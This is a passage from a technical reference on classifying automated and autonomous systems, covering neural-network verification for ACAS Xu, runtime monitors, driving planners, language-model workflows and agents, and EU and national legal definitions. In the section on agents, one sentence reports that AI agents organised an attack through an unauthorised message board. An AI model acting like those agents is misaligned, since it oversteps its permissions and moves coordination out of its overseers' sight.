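ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, is the opposite case. Its horizontal logic gives one of five advisories: "clear of conflict", or a weak (1.5 degrees per second) or strong (3 degrees per second) turn to the left or right. Engineers first computed this advice as a table, then compressed the table into a neural network (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018, *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*).

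Nobody filled in the table by hand. The engineers modelled an encounter between two aircraft as a Markov decision process, in which the current situation and the chosen manoeuvre determine how likely each next situation is. They then used dynamic programming, a method of optimisation that works backwards from later situations to earlier ones. In its standard form, it calculates a score for every situation s and manoeuvre a:

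Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) · max Q(s′, a′)

Here r is the immediate reward, which would be very low for a collision and slightly negative for an unnecessary alert. P is the probability that situation s′ comes next, and the last term is the score of the best manoeuvre available in s′. The sum runs over all possible next situations. Once the scores are known, the aircraft looks up its situation and takes the manoeuvre with the highest score.

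Seven quantities describe a situation: the distance to the other aircraft, its direction, its heading, both speeds, the time until the two aircraft are no longer safely separated in height, and the previous advisory. The full table of scores took up hundreds of gigabytes. After engineers reduced it by a factor of 180, it still held 600 million scores for 120 million situations and needed over 2 gigabytes, too much for certified aircraft computers. Julian and colleagues trained a network to reproduce the scores, and it needed only 2.4 megabytes.

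The network only approximated the table. Trained with an ordinary loss function, it gave the same turning advice as the table in only 72 to 74 per cent of cases. A loss function that penalised changes in the ranking of manoeuvres more heavily raised this to between 90 and 94 per cent. The network did better than the table on most measures in simulated encounters, so a difference was not necessarily a mistake, but somebody still had to find out where the differences were. Checking the 120 million situations in the table would not have been enough, because the network also calculates its own scores for all the situations in between.

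In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) looked for proofs instead. They examined a later version with 45 small networks, one for each combination of previous advisory and time to the loss of vertical separation. Each network had five inputs and 300 units called ReLUs, spread over six layers. A ReLU passes on a positive number unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. Once you know which of these each unit does, the whole network reduces to linear equations that a standard solver can handle. But 300 units allow 2³⁰⁰ combinations, a 91-digit number and far too many to check one by one.

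The Reluplex program avoids going through most of them. It searches for an input that would violate a stated property, and at first lets some units break the ReLU rule. It then repairs these units one by one, and considers the two cases for a unit separately only if repeated repairs fail. Often, after it had done this for about a tenth of the units, the limits on the rest were so tight that no choice between the two cases remained. Finding a violating input refutes the property, while showing that none can exist proves it for every input in the range.

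| Property | Networks tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| **Other aircraft far away and much slower:** the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a fixed limit (in these networks, low scores are good) | 45 | Proved for 41, no answer in time for 4 |
| **Similar conditions:** "clear of conflict" is never the worst-rated advisory | 36 | Proved for 1, refuted for 35 |
| **Other aircraft directly ahead:** never "clear of conflict" (two versions of the property) | 42 for each version | Proved for all |
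| **Other aircraft near and approaching from the left:** "strong right" | 1 | Proved |
| **Large vertical separation:** never a strong turn | 1 | No answer in time |
| **Large vertical separation after "weak left":** only "clear of conflict" or "weak left" | 1 | Refuted |
| **Consistent advice in a particular region** (three properties) | 1 for each property | Proved for all |

The 35 refutations turned out to be harmless. The networks tended strongly to repeat their previous advisory, even when the other aircraft was far away, and the engineers decided this was acceptable. The refuted property about "weak left" was more serious, because the program found an input for which the network contradicted the table. Simulations had already shown signs of this discrepancy, and the engineers planned to retrain the network.

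Katz and colleagues used rounded arithmetic for speed, and they concede that their safeguards against rounding errors do not guarantee that the proofs are correct. They also did not prove that an aircraft following the advice will avoid a collision, which depends on how both aircraft move afterwards. Still, subject to the rounding problem, engineers know that 42 of these networks never report "clear of conflict" in the specified situations with another aircraft directly ahead, even though nobody wrote that as a rule or can point to the parameters responsible. Knight's staff had no comparable knowledge of their program, although people had written it line by line.

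### What verification tools can handle in 2025 and 2026

Katz and colleagues show that checking a property of a ReLU network is an NP-complete problem. No known method solves such problems quickly in every case, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. Progress therefore depends on tools that are fast for the networks people use.

The annual VNN-COMP contest gives an idea of how much neural network verification tools have progressed. Each problem consists of a network, a range of inputs, a property to check and a time limit. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports eight teams and 25 sets of problems. The 2026 contest listed 13 tools and 30 sets, with 553 networks and 3,618 problems in total.

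The contest still includes the ACAS Xu networks, which have about 13,000 parameters each. In 2026 the time limit for them averaged about two minutes, whereas Reluplex had needed more than two and a half hours per network to prove the first property in the table. The contest also includes VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters and about 150,000 input values, the same image size as in the calculation above. But the tools can't necessarily solve every problem about a network in the contest, and both reports still call neural-network verification "an open problem".

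The test cases can be much smaller than the systems people want to check. Today's language models are transformers with billions of parameters. The contest's image transformers were deliberately kept small, with only two or three layers and fewer than 80,000 parameters, and they classify only about 60 per cent of ordinary test images correctly.

The properties are also narrower than "the network recognises people". For the image transformers, a tool has to prove that the classification of one picture stays the same if every colour value changes by at most one level out of 256. Testing couldn't check every such variant, since even a picture of 32 by 32 pixels has more than 10^1,465 of them. But the proof covers only these variants, which all look the same to a person.

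The inputs of ACAS Xu are distances, angles and speeds, so an engineer can specify "directly ahead" in numbers and say what should happen there. Nobody can specify "an image of a person" in this way. One set of problems in the contest gets around this by using a second network to generate road images from five numbers, including the distance to the vehicle in front. The tools then check whether a network that reads those images estimates that distance correctly. Such a proof covers whole ranges of distances, but only for generated images, and a real camera may produce others.

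An assessor who relies on a proof also relies on the tool that found it. The contest for these tools gives 10 points for a correct answer and deducts 150 for a wrong one. The developer of one entrant, SobolBox, describes its claims that a property holds as "high-confidence but unsound", meaning that they can be wrong. Another entrant, vibecheck, came second in 2026, and its developers built it in two months with an AI coding assistant. A manufacturer who submits a proof should therefore name the tool and its version, and preferably confirm the result with a second tool.

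### Whose knowledge counts

Adler's criterion also leaves unclear whom "we" refers to. The engineer who wrote the braking formula knows when the robot will brake but a new packer does not, so the same robot would be automated for its developer and autonomous for its user.

Under this test, a system could also change class without anyone modifying it. If the only engineer who understands an old control program retires, the program would become autonomous. Each property that Katz and colleagues proved about the ACAS Xu networks would move those networks closer to being automated, although their parameters stayed the same. This makes the test awkward to use in a contract or an approval, which needs a classification that lasts until somebody modifies the machine.

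Defenders of the criterion can answer that some judgements ought to depend on what people know. A supplier with all the training records may be able to justify a claim about a network that its customer cannot, even though both have the same network. Defenders can also specify whose knowledge counts, such as that of the people responsible for the safety argument, given access to all the manufacturer's documents, so that the packer's ignorance no longer matters. But this only partly answers the objection, because the classification still changes when documents go missing or somebody finds a new proof.

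*Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (Adler and Klaes, 2022) provides a better definition. It uses "autonomous" for systems that adapt their behaviour closely to the situation in a complex environment, depend little or not at all on an operator in critical situations, and contain some software that people can hardly interpret. Autonomy is then a matter of degree, based on how much the system depends on an operator and how interpretable it is. Learning more about how a network works makes the system slightly less autonomous instead of moving it into another class.

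They treat the term "AI" in the same way, reserving it for software that nobody explicitly programmed and that is hard to interpret. They do not count an expert system as AI if people can interpret it, although the draft of the EU's AI Act at the time listed expert systems among AI techniques. This also answers most of the objection about users, because a trained person can read an expert system's rules even if a packer has no idea what it will conclude.

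"Hard to interpret" still means hard for somebody, so the criterion still depends partly on the observer. It depends much less on who that observer is, because the difficulty lies mainly in the software and changes only when methods of analysis improve. Adler and Klaes have made the criterion more stable by moving it closer to the specification test. The larger problem is that interpretability and predictability are different. Power Peg's code was readable, yet nobody had predicted what it would do. The ACAS Xu networks are hard to interpret, but engineers have proved some of their behaviour.

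Another way to avoid depending on the observer is to look at how the system makes decisions. Rakow (2023), in *Framing Relevance for Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, calls a decision autonomous if it is the best choice given the system's beliefs, meaning its internal picture of the world. An automatic system follows rules whether or not they make sense given those beliefs.

In her example, a car has to decide whether to turn across the path of another car. Red cars are fast and blue cars are slow, and the turn is safe only if the other car is fast. A faulty sensor swaps the two colours. A car that decides autonomously relies on the sensor, mistakes a slow blue car for a fast red one, and turns into its path. An engineer who knows about the fault can add a rule that reverses the decision. The car then acts correctly, but automatically, because it now turns when its own information indicates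 that turning is unsafe.

This classification doesn't depend on an outside observer or require the system to be unpredictable. Anyone who knows the car's beliefs and goals can calculate what it will do. The method works best for systems that store an explicit model of their surroundings, such as the planning programs described earlier. It is much harder to apply to a network that turns camera images directly into braking commands, because it is hard to tell how the network represents the situation.

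### What to record about predictability

A single entry such as "predictable: yes" is of little use in a safety file. Answering the three questions separately for each function is better. The entries for the two versions of the warehouse robot's brake might look like this.

| Question | Braking formula | Trained network |
|---|---|---|
| **Does the same input always give the same output?** | Yes, for a given software version | Yes, if the parameters, the software that runs them and the processor stay the same |
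| **Can an engineer work out the output from a description of the situation?** | Yes, from the speed and the measured distance | No, only by running the network on a particular image |
| **Has somebody checked every input?** | Yes, by calculation for all permitted speeds and distances | No, at best for small changes to selected images |

Each answer should include who established it, what evidence they used and which version they examined. It should also include a check that every robot in the warehouse is running that version, because Knight Capital's trading system failed even though seven of its eight servers had the correct software.

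## Classifying designs that mix written and learned parts

In the examples so far, the warehouse robot has braked using either a formula or a trained network. Real products usually contain both, and a manufacturer can truthfully call such a product "AI-based" or "rule-based" depending on which part it chooses to describe. The specification test classifies each part, but an assessor also has to classify the function the parts perform together.

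### Tracing the path from sensor to action

The following procedure is this reference's own and doesn't come from a standard. The assessor first lists the situations that matter for the function, such as a person lying in the aisle or a wet floor. They then draw the path from the sensors to the action, with a box for every part that processes information along the way. They mark each box as written or learned by asking what someone would have to change to get different behaviour. Finally, they ask, for each box, whether replacing that part with another competent one that does the same job would change the action in the listed situations.

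The replacement part has to work well, because a broken one would change the action wherever it was in the system. If two versions that work well lead to the same action in every situation on the list, the part hardly affects the classification, however advanced it is.

Replacing a learned part with a written one is usually a thought experiment, but Look (2026), in *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones*, did it in a driving simulator. The driving model UniAD uses learned modules to detect other cars, forecast their movements and map the road, and a learned planner to choose where to drive. Look kept the perception unchanged and replaced only the planner with hand-written ones, which sent their plans to the same controller in the same format. In one scenario with a stationary car 20 metres ahead, UniAD's planner drove into the car after four seconds, while the best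 hand-written planner passed it on the left.

UniAD's planner hit a car in 182 runs. In 31 of these, the best written planner completed the route, so the choice of planner made the difference. In another 131, both planners hit a car. The perception may have missed it, or both planners may have handled it badly. Finding out would require replacing the perception too, for instance with the simulator's exact positions. Look leaves that test to future work. An assessor should likewise try replacing each component before deciding that one of them is responsible.

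### Learned perception feeding written rules

In a common design, a network finds people in the camera image and estimates their distance, and the braking formula determines when the robot brakes. If engineers replace the network, the robot may stop for a person on the floor whom the old network misclassified as packaging. If they replace the formula with one that allows for wet floors, the robot brakes earlier on them. The learned part determines whether the robot brakes for somebody, and the written part determines at what distance. Recording in the file that "the robot brakes for people according to fixed rules" would be misleading, because the formula has no effect when the network detects nobody.

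The network's errors also carry over into the formula's result. If the network overestimates the distance by half a metre, the formula's whole safety margin is gone, even though the formula is correct.

How engineers connect the two parts can matter more than what the parts are. Suppose a laser scanner measures the distance and the network only distinguishes people from cardboard boxes. One robot stops for every object unless the network classifies it as a box, so a wrong classification can cancel a necessary stop. Another robot stops for every object, and the network can only make it slow down earlier for people. A wrong classification can then make the robot's behavior less comfortable for people, but the written rule still guarantees the stop. Both robots contain the same scanner, network and formula, but a better network would make only the first less likely to hit somebody.

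### A written planner that searches for a route

The planners in Look's experiment show how written software can produce a plan that nobody wrote. A* divides the ground into half-metre squares, blocks every square that is off the drivable area or too close to a standing obstacle, and searches the rest for the best-scoring path. Hybrid A* also accounts for the direction the car is pointing and joins short arcs that the car can steer. A second program chooses the speed. One version builds a grid of distance along the path against time, blocks the cells where the car would come too close to another car's forecast position, and searches the remaining cells for a route.

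If somebody leaves four pallets in an aisle, the warehouse robot can find a path around them that no engineer has seen. An engineer who wants the robot to keep further from obstacles can still change the clearance from 50 to 80 centimetres and work out which squares this blocks. The planner therefore counts as written, like the planning programs discussed earlier. Adler's formulation gives the same result on a reasonable reading, since people captured the causal relationships even though they didn't plan the particular route.

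The numbers in such a planner may still come from data. Look tried random settings for the cost weights and clearances on 120 recorded driving scenes and kept those that best combined small position errors with few collisions. This resembles training, but each setting, such as the penalty for driving close to another car, has a name and a meaning. As with the hand-tuned motor controller, it makes sense to classify the planner as written and record which scenes its settings come from.

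### A learned planner behind a runtime monitor

A runtime monitor is a simple, separately written component that checks another component's output during operation and overrides it when a limit is crossed. In the robot, a trained network might propose a speed while a monitor reads the distance to the nearest object from the laser scanner. The monitor uses the braking formula to calculate whether the robot could stop in time at that speed, and stops the robot if it couldn't.

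Suppose the network proposes 10,000 actions in a shift and the monitor overrides 40 (the numbers are invented). The written part, the monitor, limits every action, including those it lets through, because it checks all 10,000 proposals and would stop any that broke the limit. Classifying the robot as learned because the network chose 99.6 per cent of the actions would overlook this.

Counting decisions is also a poor guide because most of them are harmless. If the aisle was empty in 9,950 cases, only 50 decisions could have hurt anybody. The monitor made 40 of those 50, or 80 per cent, although it made only 0.4 per cent of all decisions.

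The replacement question gives a more useful answer. A different network might change the robot's speed in thousands of cases, but the robot would still never exceed the limit. A less strict monitor would leave nearly all the speeds unchanged but allow some of the 40 dangerous proposals.

| Test | Result for the monitored robot |
|---|---|
| **Human control** | No human control, unless a person has a duty to step in. The monitor is not a person. |
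| **Goal** | More autonomous with the monitor than without it as far as hitting nobody is concerned, because the robot reaches that goal despite some of the network's errors. Needless stops may make it worse at delivering on time. |
| **Specification** | A learned model chooses the speed, and written rules limit it. |
| **Predictability** | Engineers can't say which speed the robot will choose, but they can say which speeds it will not exceed at a given distance. |

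In his article for Fraunhofer IESE, Adler says that a system remains autonomous even if people partly limit its autonomy to keep the risks acceptable. The monitors work in a "fully automated, but not autonomous manner", so engineers can understand them and argue that they are dependable. He classifies the whole system by the part that makes the choices and the monitor by how people built it. This is sensible as long as the network still has choices to make. If the monitor allowed only one speed in each situation, the network would have nothing to decide, and it would be odd to call the robot autonomous because of it.

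The bound is only as reliable as the monitor's information. If the monitor gets its distances from the same network that proposes the speed, both calculations omit any person the network misses. The monitor also limits only what it checks, so a rule based on the braking formula does not stop a robot from blocking a fire exit.

*Mosaic* (Le Large, Steiner and colleagues, 2026), a framework for combining driving planners, puts two planners behind a shared checker in nuPlan, a simulator based on recorded traffic. The checker assumes that other road users keep their speed and direction, and rejects any plan that would lead to an at-fault collision within two seconds. It rejected the plans of FlowDrive*, a learned planner with written post-processing, in 0.37 per cent of time steps, which happens to be close to the invented figure of 40 in 10,000. PDM-Closed, a hand-written planner, failed the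 check slightly more often, in 0.45 per cent of time steps, so written planners evidently benefit from a monitor too.

The simulated car made an emergency stop when the checker rejected both plans, which happened in 197 of 166,806 steps. Without the checker, at-fault collisions rose from 16 to 40 in 1,118 scenarios, so a component that rarely intervened prevented more than half of them. Le Large and colleagues attribute four of the remaining 16 to perception noise and to the simple forecast, which fails when another car changes speed or direction. They regard the other 12 as faults of the benchmark, such as scenarios that begin just before an unavoidable crash.

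A monitor stops working if the computer it runs on fails. Wahlster therefore includes a further technical fallback level in his reference architecture for autonomous systems. If the central controls fail completely, this level raises an alarm and puts the machine in a safe state, for example through a redundant mechanical and electronic function or radio remote control.

### One network from camera to steering

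Wahlster also describes an early case of the opposite design. Researchers at NVIDIA trained a network to turn a sequence of camera images from a test car on a country road directly into steering commands. The network is the only component in the path, so replacing it could change any action, which makes the specification test easy to apply.

Engineers call this "end-to-end" learning, but they also use the term for systems with several parts that they train together. UniAD counts as end-to-end, yet it has separate outputs for objects, forecasts and the road, which is why Look could attach other planners to it. An extra optimisation step also pushes UniAD's planned path away from predicted obstacles. An assessor who reads "end-to-end" in a data sheet should find out whether the system produces intermediate results that a person can read, and whether anything after the network can alter its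 command.

### Readable code from an AI system

Borg is the software that assigns computing jobs to machines in Google's data centres. It has to deal with what VentureBeat's *Meet AlphaEvolve, the Google AI that writes its own code* calls "stranded resources", which are left over when a machine runs out of one resource but still has others. For example, a hypothetical machine with 64 gigabytes of memory and 16 processor cores might accept a job needing 60 gigabytes and 2 cores. The other 14 cores would then sit idle because hardly any job fits in the remaining 4 gigabytes.

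AlphaEvolve, an AI system for improving computer programs, found a rule for placing jobs that reduces this waste. Users describe the problem and usually supply a simple first program, according to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026). Google Cloud explains that language models propose changes to the program, the system scores each version, and the scores guide the next round. Google DeepMind (2025) reports that the rule had been in use for over a year and, by the company's own figure, recovered an average of 0.7 per cent of Google's worldwide computing resources.

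Borg's rule for placing jobs counts as written, even though AlphaEvolve generated it, because engineers can read the code, change a line and work out the effect. Google DeepMind names interpretability, predictability and easier debugging among the practical advantages of such code. Borg also doesn't use AlphaEvolve when it turns measurements into decisions. If Google replaced AlphaEvolve with a human programmer, Borg would go on placing jobs as before until somebody installed new code. This classification differs from the one Adler's wording would give, which would make Borg's job placement autonomous because people specified the rule indirectly.

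As with code drafted by a language model, this holds only if somebody has understood the rule. To check, the assessor can give the code to an engineer who did not help produce it, change one constant and ask which jobs will now go elsewhere. If the engineer has to run the program to find out, the assessor should not record the behaviour in the file as planned by people. The classification would also change if Google let AlphaEvolve revise the rule every night and install each revision without review, because AlphaEvolve would then be part of the running system.

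The score still belongs in the file. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* reports that experts spent many months discovering hidden constraints and adjusting what AlphaEvolve optimised before it reliably moved towards valid solutions. Readable code makes a badly chosen score easier to notice, but only if someone looks for it.

### Language models in workflows and agents

In *Building effective agents* (December 2024), Erik Schluntz and Barry Zhang of the AI company Anthropic divided systems built on language models into workflows and agents. In a workflow, models and tools follow "predefined code paths", while in an agent the model directs its own process and use of tools.

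Suppose the warehouse uses a language model to handle customer emails. In a workflow, the model labels each email "late delivery", "damaged goods" or "other". Written code then looks up the order and either pays a fixed refund or forwards the email to an employee. A different model would label some emails differently, but it couldn't trigger anything outside the programmed branches. In an agent, the model receives the same email and has access to the order database, the refund function and the mail program. It decides which of these to use, in what order, and when the job is finished, so replacing the model can change the entire sequence of actions. People have written only the tools, the permissions and perhaps a maximum number of steps.

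In a workflow, written code limits what the model can do, much as the monitor limits the robot. But the classification depends on which action matters. If the model also writes the reply to the customer, a learned part determines what the company promises, even though the code controls when the reply is sent. Anthropic suggests adding programmed checks between steps. It's easy to write a check that rejects a refund of 5,000 euros, but much harder to write one that detects a careless promise in a friendly paragraph.

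Anthropic classifies the design it calls "orchestrator-workers" as a workflow, although it behaves in some ways like an agent. A central model divides the task into subtasks that nobody has defined in advance and hands them to other models. An assessor should ignore the label and record that the learned model decides the number and content of the steps.

The distinction still applies to much more capable models. A later guide, Anthropic's *Building Effective AI Agents*, in circulation in March 2026, still contrasts predefined code paths with agents that keep "dynamic control" over their decisions. It describes agents as able to recover from errors and persist until they reach a goal. Persistence makes the written limits more important, but it also makes the agent more likely to find a gap in them, as happened in July 2026 when agents organised an attack through an unauthorised message board.

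The table gives the results of three tests for all six designs, with the two arrangements of the language model listed separately.

| Design | Uncertainty it can handle | What decides | What engineers can work out beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Learned perception, written rules** | People in the postures and light that the training covered | Learned: whether to brake. Written: at what distance | The braking point, once the network has detected somebody |
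| **Written planner** | Obstacles in any arrangement, if their positions are correct | Written rules | Which areas the robot will avoid |
| **Learned planner with monitor** | As the planner alone, plus errors that the monitor catches | Learned: the action. Written: its limits | The limits |
| **One network** | Whatever the training covered | Learned model | Little, apart from properties somebody has proved |
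| **AI-written placement rule** | A changing mix of jobs | Written rules, if somebody understands them | Where a given job will go |
| **Language model in a workflow** | Requests in many different wordings | Written: the order of steps. Learned: their content | Which steps can occur |
| **Language model as an agent** | Tasks whose steps nobody can list in advance | Learned model, within its permissions | What the tools and permissions rule out |

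The table has no column for the human-control test because you can't apply that test by looking at a diagram of the software. For example, an agent that needs an employee's approval for every refund is under human control when it pays refunds, even if it chose every step leading up to the payment.

### What practitioners call autonomous

People who build and test these systems disagree about whether written rules are enough to make a system autonomous. For *Concepts in Testing of Autonomous Systems*, Song, Engström and Runeson (2021) reviewed 45 papers, held a focus group with eight participants from a network of testers in southern Sweden, and interviewed five practitioners in four sessions. Two of the practitioners worked in the automotive industry, two in mobility and one in manufacturing.

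Some of the interviewees considered it essential that an autonomous system evolves without anybody explicitly implementing its behaviour. Others insisted that a rule-based system can also be autonomous, to a more limited degree. Two software architects, interviewed together, said it can be as long as the rules provide the intelligence to handle the task. Song and colleagues treat the dispute as one about levels of autonomy, where rules can provide some autonomy and self-evolution makes full autonomy possible.

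The study had five interviewees, chosen through the researchers' contacts, so it can't show how common either opinion is. But practitioners within this small group used the word differently, so a customer and a supplier may well do the same. The self-evolution requirement is also stricter than the specification test. Taken literally, it would exclude a robotaxi whose trained network stays fixed after release.

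### How driving developers divide the work

Waymo's robotaxis had driven more than 200 million miles without a human driver by August 2026. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a trained model that proposes the car's path and a separate onboard layer that verifies it. The model also produces readable intermediate results, such as objects and parts of the road layout, for use in this verification.

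That resembles the monitored warehouse robot, except that the check is partly learned. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes the validation layer as "AI-based". The layer tests each proposed path against hard physical limits and traffic laws, using techniques that include reinforcement learning. People presumably wrote the limits, while training shaped at least part of the checking. Adler's reason for relying on a monitor, that people understand it because it is fully automated, applies only to the written part. An assessor would have to look inside the layer to trace which steps are written and which are learned.

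Other developers rely more on a single network. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) says Tesla, Wayve and Waabi use networks that turn raw sensor data directly into steering commands. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* quotes Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's head of AI, as saying that explicit modules had been easier to debug but that "codifying human values was really difficult". In a post quoted by Teslarati, he explains that the training signal passes "all the way from controls to sensor inputs". This describes how Tesla trains the network and doesn't rule out written checks on the network's commands.

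Srikanth Thirumalai, who oversees Waymo's onboard software, told Axios that pure end-to-end systems had not met the company's safety standard at its operating scale. Waymo has experience to support this, but its post gives no test results for the systems it rejected. Axios points out that the standards Waymo recommends would favour a company with its long head start.

In the Mercedes-Benz CLA, an end-to-end AI system does the main driving, and NVIDIA runs a "classical safety stack" in parallel as a safeguard. By July 2026, NVIDIA was describing this second system as a safety-certified stack for perception and planning. If it perceives the road independently, it can react to a person the AI system has missed. Although NVIDIA calls it "classical", the stack may contain trained networks, for example in its perception system. The assessor also needs to know which system prevails when the two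 disagree.

The car is sold with Level 2 assistance, but NVIDIA offers the platform for uses up to Level 4, so a system can combine written and learned parts in the same way with or without human control.

### Written and learned planners compared

In the nuPlan benchmark, learned planners don't always drive much better than written ones, so the choice between them is a practical question. The benchmark gives planners the exact positions of other road users and a detailed map, so it doesn't test perception. The score runs from 0 to 100 and combines collisions, progress, comfort and compliance with traffic rules. The second column of scores comes from interPlan, an extension of nuPlan with 80 unusual situations, such as crashed cars in the way.

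| Planner | How it chooses | nuPlan, reactive traffic | interPlan |
|---|---|---|---|
| **PDM-Closed** | Written | 92.1 | 41.2 |
| **Look's best written planner** | Written | 90.4 | – |
| **Diffusion Planner** | Learned | 82.4 | 24.7 |
| **FlowDrive** | Learned | 85.4 | 37.0 |
| **CaRL** | Learned by trial and error | 90.6 | – |
| **GIGAFLOW** | Learned by trial and error | 93.8 | – |
| **FlowDrive\*** | Learned, with written post-processing | 93.0 | 44.1 |
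| **Mosaic** | Picks between PDM-Closed and FlowDrive* | 94.2 | 54.1 |

Mosaic, which combines two kinds of planner, scores highest. Its advantage is greatest in unusual situations, where each of its two planners often fails on its own. Among planners of a single kind, written rules beat most of the learned planners but not GIGAFLOW, which learned entirely by driving against copies of itself in simulation. *RAD-LAD* (2026) also finds that many learned planners have trouble matching PDM-Closed's reliability, but claims that its own planner, RAD, clearly outperforms PDM-Closed.

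The exact ranking may be unreliable because PDM-Closed was tested among cars that behave much as it does. The other cars in nuPlan's reactive traffic follow a written rule called the Intelligent Driver Model, and PDM-Closed extends the same rule. When *nuPlan-R* (2025) replaced those cars with learned drivers, which its developers consider more realistic, the scores of the rule-based planners fell, as did the score of a planner that combines learning with written rules.

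Look's experiment with UniAD is closer to real driving because the planners had to work with imperfect perception. UniAD's own planner scored 32.0 out of 100 over 436 scenarios. Of the 16 written planners, seven scored lower and nine scored higher, the best reaching 41.8. The improvement was largest with standing and oncoming cars. There was no improvement against cars that steered towards the simulated vehicle, because the written planners relied on UniAD's forecasts, which did not anticipate the turn. A newer learned model, WA-JEPA, scored 44.9 on the same scenarios, so the result is stronger evidence about UniAD's planner than about learned planners in general.

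Still, these results weaken the German expert forum's claim that nobody could program a sensible reaction to every situation, but only as it applies to planning. They don't challenge it for perception, because every written planner in the comparison received its list of objects from a trained network or from the simulator. Written rules remain a realistic alternative for planning, so a manufacturer that says its robot needs a learned planner should be able to show how a written one performs with the same perception system.

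## Applying the definition that the law or standard uses

The four tests establish facts about a machine, but a classification has legal effect only if it uses the definition that legally applies. An assessor may have good reasons to call the warehouse robot autonomous in the German expert forum's sense and still not know whether its manufacturer needs an outside body to approve the brake. To find out, the assessor has to identify the law that covers the robot and use its wording, even if they prefer another definition.

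### Legal definitions and the tests they use

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, covers the warehouse robot but not most of the other machines discussed so far. It excludes rail transport (and therefore the driverless metro), motor vehicles that fall under EU type approval, weapons, and most household appliances.

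Cars fall under national traffic laws. Germany, for example, amended its Road Traffic Act for automated driving in 2017 and for autonomous driving in 2021, and the UK has the Automated Vehicles Act 2024. The main EU rules for flying drones are in Implementing Regulation 2019/947, and the EU's aviation agency, EASA, explains them to operators. The EU's AI Act applies across sectors, and in February 2025 the European Commission published guidelines on what counts as an AI system.

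| Text | Applies from | What it defines | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| **German Road Traffic Act, 2017 amendment** | June 2017 | A *highly or fully automated* driving function controls the car, but the driver can override it at any time and must stay ready to take over | Human control |
| **German Road Traffic Act, 2021 amendment** | July 2021 | An *autonomous* driving function performs the driving task without a driver in a defined operating area | Human control |
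| **UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024** | In stages, with full operation planned for the second half of 2027 | A vehicle travels *autonomously* if its equipment controls it and nobody is monitoring it or its surroundings in order to intervene immediately | Human control |
| **EU Machinery Regulation** | 20 January 2027 | *Autonomous mobile machinery* has a mode in which its essential safety functions work without an operator's permanent involvement | Human control, plus working safety functions |
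| **EU Machinery Regulation** | 20 January 2027 | *Self-evolving behaviour* has no definition, but the text links it to machine learning | Specification |
| **EU AI Act, Article 3(1)** | 2 February 2025 | An *AI system* infers from its input how to produce outputs, works with some independence from people and may adapt after deployment | Mainly specification |
| **EU drone regulation** | 31 December 2020 | In an *autonomous operation*, the remote pilot cannot intervene | Human control |
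| **EASA's explanation for operators** | Guidance only | An *automatic* drone flies a route set beforehand, while an *autonomous* one uses AI to cope with unforeseen situations without a pilot | Goal and specification |

Most of these definitions of "autonomous" depend on what a person does, not on how engineers produced the software. In Germany, the expert forum had made the absence of detailed programming a condition of autonomy. The 2021 amendment has no such condition, so a car that drove itself entirely by hand-written rules could have an autonomous driving function. The amendment does require a "technical supervisor", a person who can switch the vehicle off and approve manoeuvres from outside but doesn't drive it.

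Germany and the UK classify some cars differently. In Germany, a traffic-jam feature at Level 3 of SAE's J3016 is highly automated, because a driver must still stay ready to take over. In the UK, the same car can travel "autonomously", because nobody is monitoring the road while the feature is on. The British act gives the person in the driving seat a separate role, "user-in-charge", with a duty to respond when the car requests a handover. A manufacturer that copies the word "autonomous" from its British documents into its German ones would make a different legal claim about the same feature.

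The two drone definitions can give opposite answers. Suppose a drone flies a programmed route and its operator has no means of interrupting it. This is an autonomous operation under the regulation, but the drone is automatic under EASA's explanation because somebody set the route beforehand. A drone that uses a trained network to avoid unexpected obstacles while a pilot stands by with a working controller is autonomous under EASA's explanation, but its operation is not autonomous under the regulation. The regulation is the binding text, so its definition should apply. The classification matters because EASA does not allow autonomous drones in the "open" category of low-risk flights, which need no prior authorisation.

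### The warehouse robot as autonomous mobile machinery

The European Union defines autonomous mobile machinery as mobile machinery with an autonomous mode in which all the essential safety functions are ensured in its travel and working area "without permanent interaction of an operator". The warehouse robot meets this definition whether a formula or a network triggers its brake, because the definition includes nothing about software. The word "permanent" means that an operator can still step in occasionally. A robot that a person steers from a distance is remote-controlled machinery instead, and has to stop by itself if that person loses control or an expected signal doesn't arrive in time.

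Once the robot counts as autonomous mobile machinery, its manufacturer must ensure that it either works in an enclosed zone with guards or protective devices around it, or carries devices that detect people, domestic animals and other obstacles. If the risk assessment calls for it, the robot needs both. The fenced-off robot and the robot that drives among packers are both autonomous in law, but the first can rely on its fence instead of detection devices. The manufacturer must also prevent collisions while the robot drives itself to the charging station.

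Under a more general rule for self-propelled machinery, the robot must be able to slow down and stop safely in all the load, speed, ground and gradient conditions that the manufacturer allows for. If the instructions permit wet floors, the manufacturer must use the right deceleration for them in the formula and have evidence that the network brakes in time there. The manufacturer could exclude wet floors from the intended use, but the regulation also requires it to plan for reasonably foreseeable misuse. Somebody will eventually drive the robot across a freshly mopped aisle, so excluding wet floors in the manual may not be enough.

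Where relevant, the robot also needs a supervisory function that lets a person remotely receive information, stop the robot, restart it or move it to a safe position, but do nothing else. The function must also alert the supervisor to unforeseen or dangerous situations that require intervention. The robot must not be able to operate unless this function is active.

That last duty may put some of the robot's functions under human control, because the design relies on somebody to respond, but it doesn't do so for the safety functions. The regulation requires the control system to perform those by itself, even while the supervisor is giving orders. So nobody controls the braking, although a supervisor may well control what happens after the robot has stopped in front of a collapsed shelf. An assessor should record the two functions separately, as with any other machine.

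These duties apply from 20 January 2027. Until then the Machinery Directive of 2006 remains in force, and it has no category for autonomous machines. Adler and Klaes pointed out in 2022 that the safety standards supporting the directive assume detailed programming, so manufacturers could hardly use them to show that an AI-based safety function complied. Robots that manufacturers lawfully place on the market before the changeover may remain on sale afterwards.

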